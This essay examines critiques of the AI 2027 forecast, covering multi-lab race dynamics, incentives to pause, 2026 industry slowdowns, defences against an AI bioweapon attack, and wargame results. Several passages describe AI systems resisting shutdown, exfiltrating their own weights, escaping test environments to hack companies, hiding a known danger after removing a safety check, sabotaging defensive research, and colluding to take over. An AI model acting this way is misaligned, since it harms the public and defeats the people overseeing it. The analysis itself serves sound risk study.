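The blogger Peter McCluskey expects *AI 2027* to prove moderately wrong but close enough to be frightening. He is surprised that only two projects in the scenario, OpenBrain's and DeepCent's, are close enough to the front to matter, and he gives this a 20% chance. He expects three to six such projects, and he sees no sign that a gap of more than three months will open between the first and the third. He also doubts that being three months behind makes a company irrelevant, although he admits he can't give clear arguments for this.

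More projects would mean more chances for something to go visibly wrong. *AI 2027* assumes that warning signs won't be scary enough to make the developers much more careful, and McCluskey gives that assumption a 50% chance of being right. If it were independent of the number of projects, both assumptions would hold with a probability of

$$0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1.$$

On his estimates, the true figure should be somewhat higher, because he thinks alarms are less likely when there are fewer projects, but it can't be higher than 20%.

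McCluskey also questions how badly the companies want to win. In an all-out arms race, each would act as if coming second meant total defeat. He thinks they act as if first place were worth trillions of dollars, but employees of the second- and third-place companies would still get something like a billion dollars each. If they expected the winner to take everything, he would expect them to publish less about their newest techniques and complain more about their competitors' safety practices.

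### Two rivals one month behind

The closest thing to a reply is the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), written with help from Kokotajlo and Lifland. It starts from the situation at the beginning of 2026, when several companies were competing for the lead. OpenBrain enters 2027 only one month ahead of two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. The other big change from AI 2027 is that Agent-4 resists being shut down.

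All three companies accept new security requirements, but each refuses to slow down because the other two would overtake it. OpenBrain lets its AI think in "neuralese", streams of numbers that humans can't read, and NeuroMorph follows. Elaris finds that neuralese makes misbehaviour harder to catch, so it sticks to readable reasoning, which turns out to be less efficient. The companies also need revenue and investment, so they sell powerful AIs to the public earlier than OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

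In May or June, NeuroMorph's AI updates the software that dispenses medicine in a hospital network. It removes a safety check to make the program faster, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph discovers that the AI had identified the danger but not reported it. The company withdraws the model and raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris uses 7% and OpenBrain 3%. Congress passes a law requiring the companies to hand over their models for national security testing, and it spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI.

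By August the two more careful companies are falling further behind OpenBrain, and their chief executives discuss a merger. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, NeuroMorph joins Elaris, and NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the combined company. The president has the rivals' AIs test each other and then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. But Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and it later spreads around the world. In November, with China now ahead, the president forces OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to Elaris. The story ends with an arms control treaty and a secret deal in which three AIs divide up space, leaving humanity a quarter of it.

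Competition changes the story in two ways. The public gets its warning in the spring, because the dangerous AI is in use in hospitals instead of hidden in a laboratory. And when the president stops Agent-4, he can rely on another American AI that is almost as advanced.

However, the scenario doesn't show that competition makes companies careful. Its author also assumed slightly easier alignment and a more competent government than in *AI 2027*, and he says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. He gave little weight to the pressure of a closer race because OpenBrain already spends only 3% on alignment in *AI 2027*. Elaris falls behind when it is careful and recovers only after a merger and a gift of its rival's chips. OpenBrain loses most of its computing power without going to court.

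The AI Futures Project has therefore conceded McCluskey's point about the number of companies, at least as a possibility that merits its own scenario. In a comment published with the story, Kokotajlo also admitted a different flaw in *AI 2027*, that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in the slowdown ending. He found the new scenario a bit too fast and too optimistic, but still took it seriously.

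### The price of slowing down

Making an AI pursue the intended goals takes a company extra time or reduces the AI's performance, a loss known as the alignment tax. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replied to a critique by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Kokotajlo wrote that he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during an intelligence explosion. But at least one of them would also have to align its AI, and he expected the alignment tax to set a company back by more than three months.

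If one company slows down and its competitors don't, it loses as many months of its lead as the delay lasts:

| Lead before the delay | After six weeks | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | half a month behind | 2 months behind |
| 3 months | 1.5 months ahead | level |
| 6 months | 4.5 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
| 9 months | 7.5 months ahead | 6 months ahead |

The right-hand column is too favourable if Kokotajlo is right, because he expects a delay of more than three months. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain might still be able to accept that delay and stay ahead of its American rivals, though not of DeepCent. If its lead were only one month, it would fall at least two months behind. The loss would be greater during an intelligence explosion, because a rival whose AIs speed up research tenfold would do 30 months of ordinary work in three. A crowded race therefore makes warnings more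 likely, but it also means a company that acts on them falls further behind.

How much a company minds losing its lead depends on what second place is worth. Suppose that second place is worth a fraction $k$ of first place, and that a disaster would leave everyone with nothing. A company that races comes first, but its AI causes a disaster with probability $r$. If it pauses, a rival comes first, and the rival's AI causes a disaster with probability $r'$. The company does better by pausing when

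$$k(1-r') > 1-r.$$

If second place means total defeat, $k$ is zero and no level of risk justifies a pause. Suppose instead that McCluskey is right and $k$ is 0.8. A company that puts its own risk at 30% should pause if it thinks its rival's risk is only 10%, because pausing is then worth 0.72 and racing 0.70. If its rival would run the same 30% risk, pausing is worth only 0.56, so the company should keep racing. Whenever the two risks are equal, pausing gives up first place without making anyone safer.

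McCluskey's point about second place therefore makes a pause worthwhile only if the company also believes that its rivals are more careful than it is, or that they will slow down too.

### From a broken pledge to a pause

Anthropic used similar reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. As Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* summarises the argument, the world isn't much safer if Anthropic stops while other companies release dangerous models. The company had also hoped its policy might lead to laws or a treaty, but neither had followed. Holden Karnofsky, who helped create the policy, added that the old commitments had created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would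 no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the models reached the internet through an unknown vulnerability and then used stolen credentials. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced that Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these cases and adds that Meta's Muse carried out an intrusion and Google's Gemini hacked three companies. Gemini's attacks happened in May, but Google disclosed them only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* inquired.

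OpenAI became more cautious almost at once. In August it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 11 September, Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026).

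The next day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Altman backed him and said that the shift towards safety would be worth its cost, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

Later in September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters said in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

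Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training that gives a model its basic abilities. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while Anthropic improved the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had prompted the delay.

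These events count against the assumption that warning signs won't make companies much more careful. Anthropic also paused voluntarily nine months after ending its pledge, so the end of the pledge was a poor guide to its behaviour. But Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and nobody in 2026 faced evidence as alarming as OpenBrain's memo about Agent-4.

### Which pauses cost a company its position?

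OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its position because of the August pause. The company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

The September pause is a stronger candidate. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's second essay, says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The company doesn't quantify this, and it has an interest in stressing it, because the same statement calls for shared standards so that careful developers don't lose out. Still, OpenAI gave up a flagship release that autumn and says it didn't know whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards.

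Anthropic won't know how far its delay set it back until its next model comes out. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As the table shows, a six-week delay would halve a three-month lead and wipe out a one-month lead. The danger from China is smaller. Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the same delay would only shrink a six-month lead to four and a half months.

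The delay sets Anthropic back less than it seems to. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic is continuing its smaller research projects, which will make up some of the lost time. It had also raised about $81 billion on the stock market on 19 November, so it could afford to wait. And OpenAI had paused two months earlier, which matters because when rivals take turns slowing down, each gets back some of what it lost.

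Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, or has little choice. He also objects to its strategy of staying at the front to set a good example, because this encourages everyone else to race. He argues that a company could set the same example from second place. If so, Anthropic would lose less by falling to second than its strategy implies, and it could pause for longer.

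OpenAI's statement also gives McCluskey some support. In it, the company rejects a race with a sole winner. That alone would be weak evidence, but OpenAI also published its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though it considered the figures competitively sensitive. A company that expected the runner-up to lose everything would probably have kept them secret.

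### What employees asked for

Staff at the leading companies acted together much sooner than OpenBrain's staff do in AI 2027. In July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack became public, employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". He said the companies wanted to be able to slow down at some point, with a third party's support.

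One would expect this from people who are worried but don't want their own employer to fall behind. An engineer who demands that one company stop may only be helping its competitors. Employees who instead sign a letter requesting a way to slow everyone down avoid that problem, and they give up much less than they would by resigning. Amodei borrowed the letter's phrase in his September essay, though that doesn't prove the letter changed his mind.

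Researchers also influenced decisions inside the companies. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to KTVU. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. In May 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, by contrast, OpenBrain pushes out the people most worried about safety.

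The comparison is a little unfair to *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain's purge happens under a Pentagon contract that requires security clearances, at a time when AIs can replace most of the staff. In 2026 the companies still had to compete for researchers, so a company that ignored its researchers risked losing them. Companies may listen less once AIs can do the same work.

Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. Another six weeks would bring the total to three months, which is still shorter than the delay Kokotajlo expects alignment to require.

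## Would everyone else stay defenceless, as in AI 2027?

The race ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* finishes with an attack that nobody can resist. In 2029 the American and Chinese governments replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the old AIs' goals. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities. It lets them infect almost everyone before triggering them with a chemical spray, and drones kill the few survivors.

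Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, doubts that the attack would go so smoothly. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous economic and destructive power while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes, even though people in the same story have cures for cancer and ageing by 2029 and can upload their minds to computers. He argues that a world with such technology could also protect itself from a plague. He expects superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027 and thinks the extra time would help his case, but he doesn't argue about the timeline.

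This objection is about actors as well as technology. Governments, companies and ordinary people don't want to die, so nearly all of them seem better off investing in defences than staying defenceless as they do in AI 2027.

### An eighteen-fold cut in transmission

Buterin starts with equipment that engineers were already developing in 2025. Ventilation, filters and UVC, a germ-killing ultraviolet light, would clean indoor air. Some sensors would tell people within hours that they were infected, and others would look for unfamiliar genetic sequences in the environment. (Ordinary PCR tests can't do this, because they only amplify sequences that someone already knows.) New treatments would strengthen the immune system against infection in general. He guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by 3 and stronger immunity by 1.5. Together that makes

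$$4 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 18.$$

He gives the total as perhaps 10 to 20 and concludes that no existing airborne disease could spread any longer, not even measles.

A disease's basic reproduction number is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The usual estimate for measles is 12 to 18, so an 18-fold cut would bring it down to between 0.67 and 1. Buterin's claim about measles is therefore just about right for a cut of that size, though at the upper end the number would only just fall to 1. A tenfold cut would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, and measles would keep spreading.

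Multiplying the three factors also assumes that they work independently and that everyone benefits from them. Suppose instead that a fraction $c$ of transmission would happen in places with the full 18-fold protection, and the rest in places with none. A disease with reproduction number $R_0$ then dies out only if

$$R_0\left(1 - \tfrac{17}{18}c\right) < 1.$$

$c$ has to be above about 71% for a disease with a reproduction number of 3, and almost 99% for one as contagious as measles, with a reproduction number of 15. A few unprotected schools and trains would be enough to keep the more contagious disease spreading. The LessWrong commenter Viliam guessed that under 1% of people would prepare themselves, so governments would have to provide most of the protection.

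Even defences that only just worked would defeat the attack *AI 2027* describes. If each case infects two-thirds of another person on average, each chain of infection reaches about three people in total, including the first. To infect everyone, Consensus-1 would have to infect a third of humanity directly, which it couldn't do with a dozen releases. But Consensus-1 might get past one layer of the defence. If the sensors missed a pathogen, the other defences would cut its transmission only sixfold, and one as contagious as measles would still have a reproduction number of 2 to 3.

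Buterin says his argument about disease doesn't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules). He thinks neither could give an attacker as sudden and complete a victory as the bioweapons do in the scenario.

A year after his post, few people seemed to think that such defences were ready. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), almost all AI experts say their greatest fear is a pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly to stop. They worry that AI will help someone make it before governments and industry have perfected detection and prevention. Axios calls this plausible but unlikely. The attacker would be a human with an AI's help, so a government has reason to buy the filters even if it thinks an AI takeover is nonsense.

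The government in *AI 2027* has that reason in July 2027, when it fears what terrorists could do with Agent-3-mini's weights. Yet the AI Futures Project describes no programme that summer to clean the air in American buildings.

### Software and persuasion

Filters and sensors are useless if an attacker can switch them off or convince people that they don't need them. Buterin therefore sets three preconditions. Local authorities outside Consensus-1's control, whether human or AI, must run physical security. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, since governments might choose local and open-source systems or might lazily depend on a single supplier.

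He admits that he is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most security experts are. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would do a lot of damage at first. But if everyone had such tools, developers could find the bugs before releasing their software, leaving the attacker nothing to exploit. Some flaws would remain because it is hard to specify exactly what people want a program to do, and because companies would still tolerate bugs in unimportant products. He doesn't think either exception applies to the systems that keep people alive. Hardware would need similar care, with factories designed so that others can check the chips they make.

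His evidence that this is already happening is weak. He cites a chart of falling bug rates in carefully secured code, taken from a survey that an OpenAI research tool compiled. He has a better argument from the scenario itself, in which a hundred million superintelligent copies think at 2,400 times human speed. If all of them together can't write secure code, he says, superintelligence is much less powerful than the AI Futures Project imagines. This argument overlooks the possibility that they can write secure code but choose not to.

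Events in 2026 support both the short-term worry and the long-term hope. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but the White House had already ordered a plan to get the latest models to hospitals, the sort of response Buterin expects.

Buterin wants people to have an AI that is loyal to them and runs on their own device to protect them from persuasion. It could help its owner see through a trick even if it were slightly weaker than the persuader. An app in Taiwan already does something similar on a small scale by checking messages on a user's phone for scams and rumours. Buterin doubts that everyone would have a good defensive AI in time, but if everything important happens within one election cycle, it may be enough to protect politicians, civil servants and some company staff.

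Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, hadn't read Buterin's post, but he challenged everyone who expects defensive AI to keep up. Chatbots have drawn some users into delusions, and he saw no sign of an AI that talks people out of them. He argued that such an AI should be much easier to build than a defence against superintelligence, and that people had reason to want it.

A loyal AI might also have little to detect. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 mostly does ordinary lobbying and office politics, and its advice is usually excellent. The AI Futures Project thinks the plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. A politician's own AI could warn him about a false claim, but would have a much harder time showing that a series of good recommendations was making OpenBrain too powerful.

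### Would the risk of failure deter an attack?

Buterin claims only that an AI already in a powerful position might not attack if the attack would probably fail at least in part. A full biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous whatever people did, and he doesn't claim that they would win cleanly.

Suppose that a complete takeover is worth 1 to Consensus-1 and losing everything is worth 0. Let $v$ be the value of leaving things as they are, $p$ the chance that an attack succeeds completely and $f$ the value of an attack that partly fails. Consensus-1 does better by attacking when

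$$p + (1-p)f > v.$$

If Consensus-1 already has most of what it wants, $v$ might be 0.9. An 80% chance of success then isn't enough if failure would leave it with nothing, because attacking is worth only 0.8. But if a failed attack would merely lead to a messy war that it would probably win, with $f$ at 0.7, attacking is worth 0.94 and Consensus-1 should go ahead.

Deterrence therefore requires the survivors to be able to hurt Consensus-1, and filters don't let them do that. Kokotajlo agreed that measures like Buterin's could prevent a single decisive strike, but denied that they could win the war that followed. If France protected its power grid from hacking, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies.

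An AI could also wait for better odds. According to the AI Futures Project, Consensus-1 delays its betrayal unusually long because it wants to be sure of success and can improve its chances by gaining power. This supports Buterin's view that the risk of failure would affect its behaviour. But it also means that the defences would only postpone the attack unless they improved as quickly as Consensus-1's power grew.

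### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo's main reply was that nobody in the race ending has a trustworthy AI to build the defences with. OpenBrain wrongly believes that its AI is loyal. DeepCent has raced just as hard, so its AI also pursues goals its makers didn't intend. American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese-made defensive AI in any case, and Kokotajlo thinks they would be right not to. Academics or small companies might learn to make a loyal human-level AI in 2028, but by then OpenBrain's AIs could hold them back with regulations and distractions.

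He also imagines, though *AI 2027* doesn't spell this out, that the leading companies and their AIs buy, join or crush their competitors during 2028. The cures for cancer and ageing would then come almost entirely from the AIs that are planning the takeover, so people could have wonderful medicine and still have no independent source of protection.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, said of each defensive technology that if it would stop the takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or could supply a poor version. He added that more companies wouldn't necessarily help, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods and data.

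These replies are convincing about wearable devices that print medicines into the bloodstream, which Buterin expects by 2030, but much less convincing about filters and lamps. Human engineers could design those without a superintelligence, and a government could install many of them before OpenBrain's AIs had any influence over policy.

Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of AI takeover, thought that sabotaging research might also expose the AIs. OpenBrain's employees want to live, so they could ask an AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the staff would have reason to suspect the AI and could train it not to hold back. Davidson admitted that OpenBrain probably wouldn't go to so much trouble.

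Kokotajlo answered by comparing OpenBrain's AIs to OpenAI. Many people want to stop OpenAI's leaders from gaining unaccountable power, he argued, and experts could list reforms that the company isn't making. OpenAI can avoid making them because nobody can show that it is acting in bad faith. OpenBrain's AIs could likewise fund impressive defensive projects and leave out the ones that would work.

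Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought the analogy favoured the AIs too much. He argued that a few campaign groups can't change OpenAI's course, but the American government and most of civil society acting together probably could, and OpenBrain has at least that much power over its own AIs. Kokotajlo agreed for a company whose staff all distrust their AI and want the defences, but he had imagined one where the leaders trust it and a few people lower down are worried. They therefore disagreed mostly about whether OpenBrain's leaders would be suspicious, and in the race ending those leaders have already voted to keep using Agent-4.

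### Months behind, years to build

Kokotajlo conceded that a rival with a trustworthy AI could prepare defences against any particular attack, but feared the rival would still lose if it was six months behind. The stronger AI might think of a strategy the weaker one had missed, or sabotage its countermeasures. Davidson replied that factories, robots and construction take years, so six months shouldn't matter so much.

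The dates in *AI 2027* support Davidson's argument, because Consensus-1 doesn't attack until mid-2030. Suppose the leading AI could have begun fitting sensors and filters to buildings in mid-2028. A rival six months behind could have begun at the start of 2029, 18 months before the attack. It couldn't have reached every building in that time, but it could have protected hospitals, barracks and many large cities. A six-month delay is much more serious for software, where an attacker could use a new method everywhere within hours.

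Davidson therefore concluded that if one trustworthy AI can protect people even when it is somewhat behind, it is a mistake to merge all the American projects into one, as happens in the slowdown ending. The merger removes the chance that a second laboratory gets alignment right. Kokotajlo worried that the alignment tax would leave a careful company too far behind.

### If all the strongest AIs are misaligned

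Several misaligned AIs would not necessarily keep one another in check. Finnveden expected them to cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter, GideonF, thought one of them might do better by siding with people. For example, if three AIs were going to split everything equally, humanity could offer one of them 80% to help defeat the other two. Thane Ruthenis replied that people couldn't enforce such a deal and that the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful.

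Davidson thought people had some advantages as partners. They can make binding promises through courts, whereas AIs that are all lying and breaking the law have little reason to trust one another, and a single informer could expose the plot. Finnveden replied that the AIs could arrange for each to keep some power after the takeover, so they wouldn't need to trust one another. He also thought people probably wouldn't offer a large share of the future even if it would save them, and might not be able to tell which AI was honest. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would be competent enough to look for useful deals and that humans might not be.

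If all the strongest AIs are misaligned, most of Buterin's argument fails, because it depends on someone using the advances of 2028 and 2029 for defence, and the only systems able to do so have a reason not to. But people can build some defences on their own before then, and *AI 2027* gives no good reason for their absence.

Kokotajlo also wrote that real events would probably be much less "clean" than the scenario, with an ending perhaps more like a war than a single strike. He said the team had been under pressure to keep the story short and simple. He still considered the situation grim for humanity once the company and the government trusted a deceptive superintelligence. A messier war might leave more survivors, but he didn't expect humans to win it.

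### If one of them is not

Buterin's argument is much stronger if one leading AI is trustworthy. He says the world's second-strongest AI could install sensors, lamps and filters by 2030, and if that AI were trustworthy, it would also have a reason to do so. The AI Futures Project's later story about three close rivals partly meets this condition, since the president can have one American company's AI test another's.

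Even then, people have to choose an aligned AI. Eli Lifland, one of *AI 2027*'s co-authors, thought that in 2028, being able to check whether an AI is aligned might matter more than being able to build another aligned one. The misaligned AIs would have to keep people from discovering a reliable test, which might be difficult for AIs that were only somewhat superhuman. If they succeeded, a government could easily put a misaligned AI in charge of defences such as air filters.

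Buterin wants AI capabilities to spread so that some rival is more likely to keep up, and he thinks it is becoming riskier to oppose open models, which anyone can download. Kokotajlo agreed with him about open models. But attackers can download them too. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, includes such a case. A company releases a powerful open model with safeguards, and a research group breaks the safeguards by December 2027. Within months, hackers overwhelm retailers and city governments. The defenders do catch up, but the new defensive AIs arrive only in mid-2028, and small firms have to pay for them.

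Kokotajlo invited Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027* in about five pages, showing which defences people start on early, where the story changes and how people stop the misaligned AIs from winning by 2035. Kokotajlo predicted that Buterin would find it hard to say who builds the defensive AIs in time. That is a fair challenge for the race ending, but health ministries could install ordinary filters in 2026.

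### What America's allies could do

Allied governments do very little in *AI 2027*, though they are the obvious candidates for independent defenders. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company. Agent-3 is still internal in May 2027, so the British government knows nothing about it. According to a footnote, the European Union is just as badly informed because OpenBrain hasn't deployed its best models there. In August the White House gives its closest intelligence partners some useful information and limited access to Agent-3, mainly to secure their goodwill in case of a conflict.

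After the leak in October, the allies realise that Washington has been placating them with obsolete models. European leaders accuse America of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join in, but AI 2027 describes no sanctions, embargo or defensive programme.

The allies' ignorance explains their passivity only until July, when OpenBrain publicly announces that it has achieved AGI. Britain could also have avoided much of its ignorance by insisting earlier that its agreement cover models the company used internally. That would have required better drafting and some bargaining while OpenBrain still wanted British goodwill.

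The EU has stronger legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Based on OpenBrain's 2026 revenue, the maximum fine would be about $1 billion, less than 3% of its computing spending that year. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it would give the Commission little power over Agent-4. The Commission could act more easily against Agent-3-mini, which poses a bioweapon risk, if OpenBrain offered it in Europe.

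Two of CFG's endings show how much the result would depend on Europe's alternatives. In one, Washington restricts open models, and the Commission responds with surprise audits and higher penalties. Two American companies leave, and the others later threaten to follow. The Commission refuses to give in, and Europe has to scramble to keep essential digital services running. In the other, Europe has its own competitive AI company and can resist American lobbying more easily, and one of the five American companies leaves. *AI 2027* mentions no strong European developer, so the EU in its scenario has good reason to fear a confrontation.

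South Korea's AI law singles out high-performance systems at roughly $10^{26}$ computing operations in training, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-0 used ten times as many. Officials in Seoul would easily recognise Agent-0 as important, but they couldn't inspect a later model that never left an American data centre.

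Some of these countries would have more power through supply chains than through their regulators. Taiwan makes most of America's AI chips in the scenario. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. But an embargo after the October leak would come too late. OpenBrain would keep the chips it had, and in the race ending it reaches superintelligence in December.

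An embargo would also be dangerous for the countries that imposed it. Taiwan depends on American protection and could hardly cut off its protector while China was preparing to invade. ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate against the Netherlands. A joint threat early in 2027 to slow future deliveries unless the allies got access to OpenBrain's models would be more believable, because they would be asking America for information instead of surrender. *AI 2027* doesn't explain why nobody tries this.

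Real allies haven't been much bolder. The G7 leaders met in France on 15 June 2026, three days after the Fable 5 order had cut their countries off from Anthropic's best models. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the leaders discussed regulation and infrastructure over a working lunch with technology executives, including the heads of AI companies. They adopted nine declarations, including one on a safer digital space for children. Their texts didn't mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's own framework for companies to report on their AI.

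The Fable order also showed that a defence relying on American models would be fragile. CFG's *AI preparedness*, a set of proposals for Europe, recommends AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure, research into safer open models, and high-security data centres under European control. These measures would partly meet Buterin's first two preconditions, though European data centres wouldn't protect anyone if the models running in them were misaligned.

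Buterin worries more about the belief that safety requires one well-behaved AI to win the race and dominate the rest, because nobody could resist that AI if it turned out to be misaligned. Kokotajlo agreed with him in July 2025 and said he wanted international coordination instead. A year later, the AI Futures Project recommended that "multiple companies across multiple countries" develop AI slowly and safely (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026). Thomas Larsen told Axios that this should take many years, perhaps a decade. That would also be long enough to put better filters in most buildings.

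## What people did when they played the actors' roles

When critics object that a president or a Chinese leader would behave differently, the AI Futures Project can point to the roughly 25 tabletop exercises that informed *AI 2027*. Several other groups have run similar exercises and described what their players did. Their results support the scenario on espionage, racing and the neglect of safety, but cast doubt on China's patience. They also suggest that Washington's choices would depend heavily on how clearly officials could see the danger.

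An exercise can test only what its rules let the players decide. If the organisers decide how fast AI improves, for example, the players can't show that it will improve more slowly than they assumed.

### An afternoon as a rogue AI

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, AI researcher Steven Adler describes a dozen-person AI Futures session in which he played the AI. Two others played the American president and his chief of staff, and another represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, and the AI got better at many things from round to round, including training its successors.

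Someone from the *AI 2027* team ran the session. The pace of progress came from the scenario, so players could not find that research had stalled or that the world had until 2032 to prepare. They could still change how governments and companies reacted, and the story didn't have to finish with either of the published endings.

The rules also left the AI's values to chance, whereas in *AI 2027* Agent-4 has hidden goals of its own whichever way OpenBrain's committee votes. In the session, Adler rolled dice and got an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. A luckier roll would have given the president a loyal AI, and racing ahead might then have turned out well for him. The outcome of a single session is therefore weak evidence of whether the president chose sensibly, because he didn't know what Adler had rolled when he made his choice.

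Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence and that a real one would probably have planned better. When the humans win such a game, they have only beaten an opponent with human intelligence.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

The best evidence on how often players behave in a certain way comes from a game called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reviews 43 games that Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Baidu or Tencent. Most games had 8 to 12 players, though a few at conferences were much larger. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. A full game takes four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing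 the future of AI*.

Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policies and divides its research effort among projects without knowing what the others have chosen, and it can keep its choices secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, using dice and scores for each team's military, cyber and diplomatic strength. The technology leads up to "radically transformative AI", which is roughly AGI with effects on the scale of farming or the steam engine.

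| What players did | How often | What happens in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Stole model weights or research secrets | Among the most common events | China steals Agent-2 |
| Companies raced one another | Almost always, if research was public | OpenBrain pulls months ahead in secret |
| The runner-up attacked to stop the leader | In quite a few games | China hacks but never goes to war |
| China seized Taiwan's chip factories | In about a third of recent games | China prepares to invade |
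| Teams agreed to slow down or build the final AI jointly | In a few games, often with cheating | America and China reach a deal only once superintelligent AIs help negotiate it |
| A team delayed deploying the final AI for safety's sake | Never | OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model in one ending |

Gruetzemacher and his co-authors built some of the racing into the game by having companies race ahead and cause trouble for governments unless the governments regulated early or prepared. They also made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, but that pace proved surprisingly accurate in the years that followed.

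Company teams neglected safety, though the rules did not make them. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their research effort into more capable AI. Near the end, they rushed to add the missing safety work or tried to get governments to pay for it. OpenBrain's tiny alignment budget in AI 2027 is consistent with this behavior.

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the final AI a chance to wait. No team waited because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew the risks well. Some players did pause earlier, before anyone had AGI, and those games tended to go better. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* falls between these cases, since OpenBrain gives up Agent-4 after reaching AGI but before it has a superintelligence. Real companies have also shown some restraint, but when OpenAI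 shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up one release, not the final AI.

Often, several teams reached the final technology on the last turn. This is more like the crowded race McCluskey expects than OpenBrain's long lead. Each team then rolled separately for safety, and the story ended badly if any of them failed. If each AI had a 70% chance of being safe, for example, two AIs would both be safe 49% of the time, and three would all be safe 34% of the time. A close finish was therefore dangerous under the rules, whatever the players did.

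Players often resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the players may have had a realistic view of markets, or may have lacked imagination, since the East India Company once dominated much of its world.

### How far governments went

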